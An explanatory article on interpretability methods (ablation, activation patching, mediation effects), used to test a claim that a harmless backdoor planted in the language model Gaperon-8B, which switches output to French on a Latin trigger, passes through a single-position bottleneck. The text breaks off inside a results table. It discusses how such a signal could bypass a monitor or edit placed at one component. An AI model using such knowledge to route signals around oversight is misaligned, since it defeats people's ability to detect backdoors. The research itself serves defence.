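# Testing whether a model component is a necessary bottleneck for information

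## How researchers intervene on a network's internal parts

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's outputs by examining and altering the network's internal parts. Researchers in the field often conclude that some piece of information has to pass through one particular part to reach the output. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) make such a claim about Gaperon-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. During pre-training, its developers planted a harmless backdoor that makes the model continue in French when a certain three-word Latin phrase follows an English text. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal from the phrase "flows through a serial bottleneck at a single position", the last one in the input, and that no parallel pathway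 carries it through the other positions.

Whether a backdoor's whole signal passes through one place matters for defending a model against it. If it does, a monitor there can catch the signal and an edit there can stop it. If part of the signal travels another way, the monitor will miss that part, and the edit may work on the test prompts but fail on others. The edit's side effects also matter. In this case, corrupting the last position stopped the switch to French but could also turn the model's output into nonsense, and Kulumba and colleagues did not measure that damage at scale.

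### Inside a transformer

Gaperon-8B, like the other language models discussed here, is a transformer. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token occupies one position in a sequence. For each position, the model keeps a vector, which in Gaperon-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vector starts as an embedding, which encodes the token itself, and then passes through a stack of layers containing attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention head moves information between positions by reading from the vectors at its own position and earlier ones, then writing a result at its own. An MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and uses them to compute the probability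 of each possible next token.

What matters most for bottleneck claims is that heads and MLPs do not replace the vector they read. They add to it. If x is the vector at some position before an attention layer with twelve heads, the vector after it is

x + h₁ + h₂ + … + h₁₂

where each h is the output of one head at that position. The MLP then adds its own output in the same way. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running total, which the field calls the residual stream, as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers communicate through it. The plain x at the front of the sum is the skip connection. Whatever the stream held before the layer is still there afterwards, unless some head or MLP writes the negative of it and so cancels it out. A token's embedding can even run straight down the stream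 to the output without passing through any layer at all.

Information can therefore bypass any single head or MLP. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers of 12 heads, and if one of those 144 heads copies a name from the start of a sentence to the end, nothing in the architecture prevents another from copying it too. Information cannot bypass the residual stream as a whole, taken at all positions between one layer and the next, because every later computation reads from it. It can usually bypass the residual stream at a single position, because later heads can fetch the same information from elsewhere in the sequence. After the last attention layer, however, only the final position can affect the next token, so a bottleneck there follows from the model's design and needs no experiment. The claim about Gaperon-8B is interesting because of what it asserts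 about earlier layers.

A component is any internal part of the network that a researcher can intervene on, such as an attention head, an MLP, the residual stream at one layer and position, or a single direction in activation space. Activations are the numbers the network computes on a given input. The source information is the fact in the input whose path the researcher is tracing, and a route is a chain of connections through which that fact can reach the output.

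### A pair of inputs and a score

Most of the methods need two inputs that differ in the source information and in little else. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard example in its study of how GPT-2 small identifies an indirect object. The clean input is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The corrupted input changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right continuation. Both inputs are ordinary English with the same grammar and the same two candidate names. The source information is which name the second clause repeats.

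Researchers score the output by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is positive when the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". Because probabilities depend exponentially on logits, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this type, always subtracting the incorrect name's logit from the correct name's. The model gave the correct name a higher probability in 99.3% of the sentences.

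Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than other scores, and this example shows why. The difference stays the same when a head raises the logits of all names equally, as it should, because such a head doesn't help the model choose between Mary and John. The score also changes smoothly, so it shows partial effects that accuracy would miss. Probability can miss heads that work against the correct answer, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. The original answer had an average probability of only 0.03 on their corrupted inputs, so no intervention could lower it by more than that, and they failed to detect one of the two harmful heads that Wang's team had found. They detected both when they used the logit difference.

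Researchers usually rescale the score so that 0 stands for the corrupted run and 1 for the clean run:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is a logit difference and "patched" refers to the run with the intervention. The scale needs some care. Suppose the clean run gives +3.5 and the corrupted run −3.5. An intervention on the corrupted run that made the model indifferent between the two names would give 0, which counts as 50% recovery, although nothing about Mary need have reached the output. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this, and advise checking the logits of the individual answers as well.

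The choice of corrupted input also affects which components researchers find. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second mention of the subject, as in the pair above, they missed most of the three "name mover" heads, which copy the answer to the end of the sentence. When they instead corrupted the two names in the first clause, they found all three with almost every variant of the method.

### Removing what a component carries

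An ablation replaces a component's activation with a value meant to carry no information about the current input. The researcher runs the model on the clean input, overwrites the activation when the model computes it, lets all later layers run as usual, and records how far the logit difference falls. Ablation methods differ in the replacement value they use.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. It needs no second input, but zero has no special meaning inside a network. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may depend on the tested component's average output as a fixed offset, which zero ablation removes along with everything else in the output. They found that the method gave noisy results.

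Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of reference inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. If a head outputs a name, for example, the average hides which name it was but preserves the fact that it was a name. What gets removed therefore depends on the reference set. Every sentence in the indirect object task repeats a name, and the model uses this repetition to find the answer, so averaging over such sentences would preserve information the model needs. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each sentence template so that every position kept its grammatical role.

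Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with the one it had on a single other input, so the inserted value is one the component really produces. However, that value also carries information from the other input. For example, an activation from the sentence about Mary giving a drink may push the output towards "John", whereas an average activation would at most leave the output favouring neither name.

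### Noising and denoising

Resample ablation is called noising when the other input is the corrupted version of the clean one. The researcher runs the corrupted sentence and stores the component's activation, then runs the clean sentence, replacing the component's activation with the stored one. If the logit difference drops, the swap has damaged the model's ability to answer "Mary".

Denoising reverses this procedure. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted sentence, inserts an activation stored from the clean one, and checks whether the clean answer returns. Both methods are commonly called activation patching.

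| Procedure | Input the model runs on | What replaces the component's activation | What the researcher measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Clean | Zeros | Fall in logit difference from the clean run |
| Mean ablation | Clean | Its average over a reference set | Fall in logit difference from the clean run |
| Noising (resample ablation) | Clean | Its activation on the corrupted input | Fall in logit difference from the clean run |
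| Denoising | Corrupted | Its activation on the clean input | Rise in logit difference from the corrupted run |

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over zero and mean ablation in most situations, because researchers can choose what differs between the two inputs. Swapping activations between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds the components that deal with the landmark, while swapping between the first sentence and its Italian translation finds those that deal with the language. Zhang and Nanda add that the corrupted input should be a normal sentence. An older method corrupts the input by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, and they found signs that this disturbs the model beyond removing the information. On clean sentences, the name movers placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Swapping the names kept that pattern with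 their roles reversed, but adding noise left the attention split between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21.

Noising and denoising test different things. During noising, the rest of the network is still processing the clean sentence, so any path that bypasses the component still carries the right answer. During denoising, the rest of the network is processing the corrupted sentence, but the inserted activation includes what earlier layers computed from the clean one. A late component can therefore restore the answer on its own even when none of the earlier components that feed into it could do so alone.

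Researchers often repeat a patch across the whole network to make a map. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports a denoising sweep on GPT-2 small, with 30 sentence pairs and one patch for each combination of 12 layers and 15 positions. Restoring the stream at the position of the correct name gave positive recovery throughout the network, and the final position became the active site only by layers 10 and 11. This is consistent with the name staying where it first appeared until late heads move it to the end.

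Kulumba and colleagues used both directions on the French backdoor. In denoising, restoring the stream at the last position recovered more and more of the French output across layers 3 to 7, where attention heads assemble the signal from the Latin words. In noising, they replaced the trigger's tokens with common English words and inserted the resulting activation at the last position in an otherwise clean run. This removed around 95% of the effect at the layers they tested this way, and it is the main evidence for the bottleneck claim.

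### Necessity, sufficiency and the choices behind them

Researchers usually treat noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency. If swapping in the corrupted activation breaks the behaviour, the component was necessary to maintain it. If swapping in the clean activation brings the behaviour back, the component was sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda use these terms, but caution that neither result implies the other and that both hold only for the kinds of prompt in the experiment. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, still labels its noising mode "necessity" and its denoising mode "sufficiency".

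A component can be sufficient for a task without being necessary for it. In a transformer that performs two copying tasks, *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that mean ablation of the second attention layer left one task largely intact, so the layer was not necessary for it. Yet giving that layer clean inputs during a corrupted run restored accuracy on the task to its normal level. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives a similar result in an idealised model, where sufficiency under patching and necessity under ablation depend on different quantities and neither limits the other without further assumptions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that evidence of sufficiency does not establish that a component is necessary or that it is the only sufficient one, and treats testing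 in both directions as one practical step towards closing that gap. Whether a drop in performance under noising supports a claim of necessity depends on how the components combine, what backups exist and what else the inserted value may have disturbed. Showing that a component is the only route for the information requires still more evidence.

The size of the drop in performance depends on decisions that papers do not always state. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identified six such decisions: how finely to divide the network, whether to alter a whole component or only one of its connections, which value to insert, at which token positions, in which direction, and whether to ablate the proposed set of components or everything outside it. They compared seven earlier studies and found no two that agreed on all six.

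They then re-examined the set of 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had proposed for the indirect object task. The original test ablated everything outside the set, and 87% of the logit difference remained. With other reasonable choices about how to run the test, the figure rose above 100% or fell below zero for the same model and heads.

Miller and colleagues give an example in which two ablation methods produce different results without any error in the experiment. They examined a tiny transformer, built by hand to report what share of the characters so far are the letter x, in which one connection supplies nothing useful except the position of each token. Positions are the same for every input, so resample ablation replaces the positional information with an identical copy and the output does not change. Zero ablation removes that information, which the model needs. Whether the connection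 counts as necessary therefore depends on whether working out positions is part of the task. Miller and colleagues see the same ambiguity in the sentence about Mary and John. Zero ablation also tests the mechanism that makes the model produce a name at all, while mean ablation leaves that mechanism intact and tests only the choice between names.

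## What makes a component a necessary bottleneck

Researchers usually call a component necessary if swapping its activation breaks the behaviour. A necessary bottleneck must meet the stricter condition that all source information affecting the output passes through it. Researchers can define this condition in terms of the network's wiring or its outputs, and the two definitions are not equivalent.

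### Two definitions

In the wiring version, the network is a graph with an arrow from each part to every part that receives its output. A component M is a bottleneck in the graph if every path from the source to the output goes through M, so that deleting M would cut the source off from the output.

For the functional version, write Y(s, c, M = m) for the output when the source information has the value s, the rest of the input is c, and the researcher holds the component at the value m. M is a bottleneck in function if

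Y(s, c, M = m) = Y(s′, c, M = m)

for every pair of source values s and s′, every c and every m. Once the researcher fixes the component, changing the source changes nothing. Both versions come from the theory of causality. Galles and Pearl (1997), in *Axioms of causal relevance*, call the graph property path interception and the functional one causal irrelevance, which they paraphrase as "Changing X will not affect Y once Z is held constant".

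A network of four nodes shows how the two are related. It has a source S, the tested component M, a second component B and an output Y = f(M, B). Suppose first that S feeds only M, while B depends only on the rest of the input, c. With M fixed at m, the output is f(m, B(c)). This expression does not contain the source value s, so the functional condition holds for any f. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives the general result that path interception implies causal irrelevance in every model with a given causal graph.

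The reverse fails. Add an arrow from S to B, so that the path S → B → Y avoids M, and let B simply copy s. Let the output be

Y = M + max(0, B − 2)

The second term is zero until B exceeds 2, just as many artificial neurons output zero below a threshold. If s is always 0 or 1, that term is always zero, and fixing M at m gives Y = m for both values. M is then a functional bottleneck, even though the graph contains a bypass. If s is 3, the bypass adds 1 to the output, and M is no longer a bottleneck. A test that used only inputs where s is 0 or 1 would not reveal this.

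Galles and Pearl trace the mismatch to transitivity. In a graph, a path from S to B and a path from B to Y always form a path from S to Y. In the example, S changes B, and setting B to 3 would change Y. Yet S does not change Y, because every value it gives B is below the threshold. Galles and Pearl prove that causal irrelevance satisfies every axiom of path interception except transitivity.

Bypasses can also cancel each other. If one route around M adds s to the output and another subtracts it, changing the source has no visible effect once M is fixed, even though both routes carry s. The definition of causal irrelevance in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* excludes such cases by requiring the equality to hold when any other set of variables is also fixed. In this example, fixing one route would reveal the effect of the other.

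The equality must also hold for every m. Suppose B copies s and the output is M × B. With M set to zero, the output is zero for every s, so a researcher who tried only zero would wrongly conclude that M is a bottleneck. With M set to 1, the output is s, so information about s can bypass M.

### Bottlenecks from design and from training

A bottleneck in the graph holds for any weights, but one that exists only in function depends on the trained weights, so further training could open a bypass without any change to the design. Galles and Pearl make a similar distinction for causal irrelevance, which they call stable if it survives every change to a model's functions that leaves each function with the same input variables. They prove that in models where all irrelevance is stable, path interception coincides with a probabilistic version of causal irrelevance.

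In an ordinary transformer, no single attention head or MLP is a bottleneck by design, because information can bypass it through the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) treats heads and MLPs as nodes in a graph where each can influence any later one, including those several layers away. The exception is a toy transformer with only one head, where a fact from early in the sentence can reach the end only through that head.

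A claim that one head is a bottleneck is therefore a claim about function, and it is incomplete unless it specifies the information, the inputs and the score it applies to. In the sentence about Mary and John, one head could in principle be the only component that carries information about which name the second clause repeats, while carrying none about the fact that a name should come next. Another head might carry that information in sentences with a different structure. The score matters because the logit difference between the two names cannot detect a bypass that raises or lowers both logits equally.

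### Trivial cases

Some components, such as full layers, are bottlenecks for all information. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys interpretability research by the kind of mediator each study uses, meaning the internal part through which an input affects the output. It calls a full layer a "causal bottleneck". If a researcher replaces all of a layer's activations with those from a second input, the model's output is the same as if it had received the second input from the start. This is true of any transformer, trained or not, which is why, according to the survey, researchers seldom use full layers as mediators.

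A layer's output is a bottleneck because it includes what the skip connection carries past the MLP and attention block inside the layer. The outputs of the MLP and attention block are not bottlenecks, though the survey uses one symbol for all three outputs, which could suggest that they are.

The last position also passes automatically, but only after the last attention layer, because the model computes the next-token logits from that position's final vector alone (*Causal Tongue-Tie*, 2026).

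A bottleneck claim becomes more informative as the component gets smaller. On a prompt of 50 tokens, one layer of Gaperon-8B's residual stream holds 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 numbers, and all information about the prompt has to pass through them. The stream at one position holds 4,096 numbers, and a single direction in it holds one. In a graph, any set of nodes that contains a cut is itself a cut, so if a small component is a bottleneck, every larger component that contains it is too, but the reverse does not follow. Mueller and colleagues apply a similar standard to explanations in general, looking for the fewest causes that account for the most behaviour. They add that the causes must be "non-trivial", because otherwise a researcher could name the entire network as a single mediator.

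### Similar claims with different meanings

Papers often call a component "necessary" if removing it makes performance worse. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) uses the word this way for features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The study subtracted one feature's direction at a time from the residual stream and measured the drop in the logit of the token that most activates that feature. The drop was statistically significant in all eight combinations of model and autoencoder. The features therefore contribute to the logit, but the drop would also be significant if most of the information arrived by other routes.

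A component can be sufficient without being a bottleneck. If components M and B each carry a full copy of the source and the output responds to either, restoring M alone brings back the right answer, but the source can still affect the output through B when M is fixed.

A component may also carry only part of the effect. In causal mediation analysis, the framework behind Mueller and colleagues' survey, the total effect is the change in output when the whole input changes, and the indirect effect is the change in output when only the mediator takes its value from the other input. The two are equal for a necessary bottleneck, for every pair of inputs that differ only in the source information, but they usually differ for a partial mediator. In Gaperon-8B, Kulumba and colleagues found that restoring the output of the last layer's MLP recovered 62% of the French signal, three times as much as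 the next-largest component. The heads that assemble the signal in the early layers each accounted for about 3% at most, and the top ten together accounted for 20–25%.

Neuroscientists use "bottleneck" for a place where many pathways cross. Griffis, Nenert and colleagues (2016), in *Damage to white matter bottlenecks contributes to language impairments*, studied 43 people with lasting language problems after a stroke in the left hemisphere. Using a brain atlas, they marked a region of less than half a cubic centimetre in the posterior temporal lobe where three long bundles of nerve fibres overlap. Patients with damage there did worse at producing words, naming pictures and understanding spoken nouns. Stroke size alone did not explain this result. A statistical model that included damage to the three bundles and to nearby cortex explained 49% of the variation in naming scores, and adding damage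 to the region of overlap raised this to 72%.

Griffis and colleagues conclude that the region is a structural weak point, where one injury disrupts several pathways at once. This makes the region a hub, but each of the three language functions might still have another route around the crossing, and the study does not rule this out. A component can be a necessary bottleneck even if it serves only one function, as long as the information in question has no other route. An ablation that harms many tasks is therefore evidence of a hub, but it provides little evidence about whether any one of those tasks depends on a single route.

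In machine learning, "bottleneck" more often refers to compression, as in "information bottleneck". *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026) examines an example at the output of a language model, where one matrix turns a vector of D numbers into V logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. During training, the error signal returns through the same matrix, so it can reach the rest of the network in at most D independent directions, however large V is. Earlier researchers had called this a gradient bottleneck. Murugan sent the discarded part of the signal back by several other routes, and the experiments did not establish that losing it harms learning.

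*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) applies the idea of compression to the last position, which has to fit what it takes from all earlier tokens into one vector before predicting the next. A narrow channel limits how much information can pass, but it isn't necessary if the information can also take another route. A necessary bottleneck can have much more capacity than the information requires. In Gaperon-8B, the vector that carries whether a prompt contains the Latin trigger, a yes-or-no fact, has 4,096 numbers.

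### The French trigger, layer by layer

Kulumba and colleagues claim that the last position is a bottleneck at every one of Gaperon-8B's 32 layers. Their test is the noising experiment from the previous section, and they report its result as

mitigation = 100% − recovery

where recovery now uses the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. If the last position were a perfect bottleneck, inserting its corrupted value would produce exactly the corrupted run's output, and mitigation would be 100%. When they corrupted the trigger with Gaussian noise, which replaces its embeddings with random numbers, mitigation exceeded 100% at every layer. When they used common English words instead, at layers 5, 15 and 31, it was around 95%.

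The figures above 100% mean that the patched output was further from French than the fully corrupted one. This points to damage beyond the loss of the trigger, so these figures are not stronger evidence than 100% would be. Under Gaussian noise, the model produced repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags in 6 of 10 test cases. The result with English words is easier to interpret. The median score was about +5.5 with the trigger and −2.4 with neutral words in its place, so the remaining 5% is roughly 0.4 of a logit. That is small, but a weak bypass would also leave a small remainder.

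A bigger problem is the trigger's position in the prompts. Kulumba and colleagues always put the nine-token trigger at the end, so the ninth token was always at the last position. Heads read only from their own and earlier positions, so no other position could hold information about the ninth token, and the last position is a bottleneck for that token by design at every layer. If the model needs the ninth token to recognise the trigger, overwriting the last position at any layer will stop the switch to French, wherever the information from the other eight tokens is.

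The denoising experiment is more informative about those eight tokens. It keeps the last position at its value from the triggered run while the other trigger positions are corrupt. This is close to the test in the functional definition, which is to fix M, change the source and see whether the output changes. At layer 0 the output changed almost completely. The score was about −1.0, close to the corrupted run's −0.9, although restoring all nine trigger positions brought back about 100% of the French signal. The last position is therefore not a bottleneck at layer 0, even though mitigation there was above 100%. It becomes one, at least approximately, as heads copy information from the earlier tokens into it.

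| Layers | Evidence from Kulumba and colleagues | Is the last position a bottleneck for the first eight trigger tokens? |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Restoring it recovers almost nothing at layer 0; at layer 3 it recovers 1% with Gaussian noise and 47% with English words | No |
| 4–7 | Recovery rises, most steeply at layers 4 and 5 | Increasingly, as a result of training |
| 8–17 | The last position carries the signal, but heads may still read the trigger's other positions | Perhaps only in part |
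| 18–27 | Stopping heads from reading the trigger's positions in late layers has no effect | Probably, as a result of training |
| 28–31 | Corrupting the other eight positions has almost no effect | Yes, as a result of training |
| After the last attention step | Only the last position feeds the next token | Yes, by design |

The evidence is least certain for the middle layers. When Kulumba and colleagues zeroed the stored values through which heads read the trigger's positions, the French signal weakened as they extended the block from the late layers back towards layer 17. Restoring the output of layer 17's attention also recovered 22% of the signal on average, with wide variation between prompts. If heads in that layer fetch trigger information from earlier positions, the information can bypass the last position at layers 8 to 16, and the claim that no parallel pathway exists is too strong.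 However, removing layer 17's attention output, or its heads individually, did not reduce the effect much. Kulumba and colleagues say the layer's role is unclear.

They directly tested the other eight positions only from layer 28 onwards. Corrupting all eight together had almost no effect, and corrupting the last position as well raised mitigation to about 108%. This is good evidence against a bypass in the final four layers, but by then the model has little computation left to use one.

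The model therefore learned to gather the trigger at the last position early, although its design would have allowed attention heads to leave the first eight tokens' information in place until layer 31 and fetch it then. To separate this learned behaviour from the effect of the ninth token, a researcher could change only the first two Latin words and keep the third, or put ordinary English text after the trigger. With English text after the trigger, the last position would no longer contain a trigger token, so a bottleneck there in the middle layers would not be due to the phrase ending there.

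The result is also limited in scope because the score covers only the first token after the prompt. Each generated token occupies a new position, where heads can attend to all earlier positions, so a bottleneck for the first French word may not be one for the rest of the sentence.

The component is also not selective. Everything the model uses to choose the next word has to reach the last position, which helps explain why corrupting the component can produce nonsense as well as stop the French. A smaller component that carried the trigger and little else would be a better target. Classifiers trained to recognise French did not detect the signal in the middle layers, so Kulumba and colleagues suggest that it crosses them in directions separate from the one that marks ordinary French. But the direction for ordinary French was poorly defined at layers 16 to 29, and they leave open whether the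 two can be separated.

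## How interaction between components can look like a bottleneck

At layer 0 of Gaperon-8B, corrupting the last position stopped the switch to French, but restoring that position alone recovered almost none of the French signal, because the model needed the ninth trigger token there together with the eight before it. Corrupting the position (noising) would have given the same result if it had been the only route for the whole trigger. Nearly all of the measured effect was an interaction effect, which is the part of a component's effect that depends on what the rest of the network is carrying at the same time.

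### Four runs of the model

Call the clean input a and the corrupted input a′, and let M(a) and M(a′) be the tested component's activations on them. Two ordinary runs and two patched runs give four outputs:

| Output | Input the model runs on | Component's activation |
|---|---|---|
| Y(a) | Clean | Clean |
| Y(a′) | Corrupted | Corrupted |
| Y(a, M(a′)) (noising) | Clean | Corrupted |
| Y(a′, M(a)) (denoising) | Corrupted | Clean |

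Causal mediation analysis names the differences between them:

- The total effect, TE = Y(a) − Y(a′), is the change in the score when the whole input changes.
- The pure indirect effect, PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′), is the gain from restoring only the component, which is what denoising measures.
- The pure direct effect, PDE = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′), is the gain from restoring everything except the component.
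- The natural indirect effect, NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)), is the loss from corrupting only the component, which is what noising measures.

PIE and PDE often do not add up to the total effect. The remainder is the interaction effect:

INT = TE − PIE − PDE = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

It follows that TE = PIE + PDE + INT. The definitions also give NIE = TE − PDE, and therefore

NIE = PIE + INT

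Noising thus measures the denoising effect plus the interaction. *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* (VanderWeele, 2013) splits effects this way for mediation studies in general. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same split applies to patching a head or MLP in a transformer, where the skip connection always bypasses the component.

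The names vary between authors, so it is safer to check the formula. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) uses "natural indirect effect" for the noising quantity, which Robins and Greenland had earlier called the total indirect effect. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) uses the same name for the denoising quantity, which VanderWeele calls the pure indirect effect. Choosing one quantity over the other can reverse a conclusion. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an example in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack a disease together. The activated protein does nothing without the drug, so Pearl's indirect effect is zero. But blocking the activation in a treated patient removes the whole benefit, so the indirect effect measured by noising equals the total effect.

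### What a sole route predicts

Suppose M is a necessary bottleneck and the two inputs differ only in the source information. By definition, changing the source changes nothing while M stays fixed. With M fixed at its corrupted value, the output on the clean input must equal the output on the corrupted one:

Y(a, M(a′)) = Y(a′), so PDE = 0

With M fixed at its clean value, the same reasoning gives

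Y(a′, M(a)) = Y(a), so PIE = TE

Substituting both results into the formula for INT gives zero. So if the component is the only route, NIE = PIE = TE and PDE = INT = 0.

Small logic gates show how other arrangements differ. In every row below, the source is 1 in the clean input and 0 in the corrupted one. M and a second component B each hold a copy of the source, and the total effect is 1.

| How the output depends on M and B | NIE | PIE | PDE | INT |
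|---|---|---|---|---|
| M only (sole route) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| M OR B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average of M and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Only the sole route gives 1 under both noising and denoising, so a researcher needs both tests to distinguish it from the AND and OR gates. Noising also gives 1 for the AND gate, where M is not a bottleneck because the source still controls the output through B when M is fixed at 1. Denoising also gives 1 for the OR gate.

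The last row shows that an interaction of zero is not enough. When M and B each supply half of the output, their effects simply add, so INT is zero although half of the information bypasses M. Rearranging the formula shows why:

INT = [Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a))] − [Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′)]

The first bracket is the effect of the bypass when M has its clean value, and the second is its effect when M has its corrupted value. If INT is not zero, at least one bracket is not zero, so source information is bypassing M. The brackets are equal when INT is zero, but both could still be large.

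In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) combine the two directions into a "bottleneck score", a smooth version of the smaller of NIE and PIE. In its sharpest form, the score is 1 for the sole route, 0 for the AND and OR gates and 0.5 for the average, so it supports a bottleneck claim only when it is close to the total effect. They used the score to search for circuits and found that searching by the noising effect alone did at least as well. However, they judged each circuit by how much behaviour it could support or disrupt and how little its removal harmed other tasks, not by whether information could bypass it.

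Even if the component passes in both directions, the four runs test only two of its values, M(a) and M(a′). A necessary bottleneck requires Y(a, m) − Y(a′, m) to be zero for every value m and every such pair of inputs. This difference is the controlled direct effect, one of four terms in a finer split in *A unification of mediation and interaction* (VanderWeele, 2014).

### When the context changes too

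These predictions can fail for a real bottleneck if the corrupted input changes more than the source. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there raises the logit of "Prize" if it receives both words. "Nobel" can affect the output only through the head.

Suppose the corrupted input replaces both words with random ones. Noising the head removes "Nobel" from what the neuron receives, so the model no longer predicts "Prize". Denoising the head gives the neuron "Nobel" with a random second word, so the model still doesn't predict "Prize". If the score is 1 when the model predicts "Prize" and 0 otherwise, the head has an NIE of 1, a PIE of 0 and an INT of 1. These values are the same as the AND gate's, although all the information about "Nobel" passes through the head.

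If the corrupted input replaces only "Nobel" and keeps "Peace", denoising the head restores "Prize". NIE and PIE are then both 1 and INT is 0, as they should be when the head is the only route. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using such narrower prompts to find which component depends on which word.

In general, let the output be f(m, c), where m is the component's activation and c is the context that later parts of the network combine with it. If the corrupted input changes m to m′ and c to c′, then

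INT = f(m, c) − f(m, c′) − f(m′, c) + f(m′, c′)

This can be nonzero even when the source has no other route, because the effect of m may depend on c. The terms cancel when c′ = c.

A bottleneck test therefore needs minimal pairs, which are inputs that differ only in the source information. If a pair also changes the grammar or the other names in the sentence, INT could come from either the altered context or source information that takes another route.

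Minimal pairs cannot reveal components whose activations are the same on both inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow differences for exploring a network, but a wide range of prompts for confirming a proposed circuit. A bottleneck test can use both by keeping the context fixed within each pair and varying it across pairs.

The results for individual prompt pairs matter as well as the average. In Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues' data on GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of PIE across pairs was larger than the absolute value of its mean for 22 of the 26 heads in the indirect object circuit. An average PDE or INT of zero could therefore come from positive and negative values that cancel, whereas if the component is the only route, both are zero for every pair.

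### Two components in series

Corrupting two components together might seem a good way to find out how they are related. Researchers compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones, and the difference is the cross-interaction:

xINT(A, B) = joint effect − NIE(A) − NIE(B)

It is positive if each component matters more once the other is gone, and negative if each matters less. The table compares four arrangements, again with 1 for the clean output and 0 for the corrupted one.

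| Arrangement | Loss from corrupting A | Loss from corrupting B | Loss from corrupting both | xINT | Loss from corrupting A while holding B clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series: source → A → B → output | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| A AND B | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| A OR B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The series and the AND pair give the same result in every joint ablation, even though A and B are both bottlenecks in the series and neither is in the AND pair. The last column, where A is ablated and B is held at its clean value, distinguishes the two. In the series, A affects the output only by changing B, so holding B at its clean value restores the output. In the AND pair, ablating A leaves B clean, so holding B changes nothing.

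The researcher has to hold the later component, B, because corrupting B and holding A clean gives a loss of 1 in both arrangements. Denoising A would also distinguish these two gates, but it fails if the corrupted input has changed something else that B needs. Holding B avoids this problem because the rest of the run uses the clean input.

*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) illustrates how easily the cross-interaction can mislead. The study ablated attention heads and selected parts of the MLPs in language models trained for medicine. In one of them, AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was 1.8 less than the sum of the separate effects, which was about 7.6. The study interprets such negative values as redundancy, but fully redundant components form an OR pair, for which the cross-interaction is positive. A negative value could equally well come from a series pair, an AND pair, or a floor on the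 score that left little for the second ablation to remove. The study cautions that this was a single, unreplicated measurement.

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) ablated one attention head while holding four later heads, the most likely carriers of its effect, at their clean outputs. In the fifth of the data with the most dust attenuation, holding these heads fixed removed only 3.0% of the ablation's effect. Holding heads fixed itself changes the computation, so the study repeated the test with four control heads and got −4.1%. The four candidates therefore carry little of the first head's effect. The rest could travel through many other heads, through MLPs or directly through the residual stream.

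### Interaction in GPT-2 small

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues measured all these quantities on 1,000 pairs of prompts from the indirect object task. Each clean sentence repeated a name, as in the one about Mary and John, and its corrupted partner used the same template with three different names. The pairs are not minimal, because the names themselves change as well as whether one repeats.

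Corrupting all 144 heads at every position lowered the logit difference by 3.68. This must also be the total effect of changing the prompt, because corrupting every head reproduces the corrupted run at the last position. The last token is the same in both prompts, and only attention heads can bring information about the names to that position.

The table shows five heads with different roles. In the notation, L9H9 is head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero.

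| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | NIE as a share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover: copies the answer to the end | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 8% |
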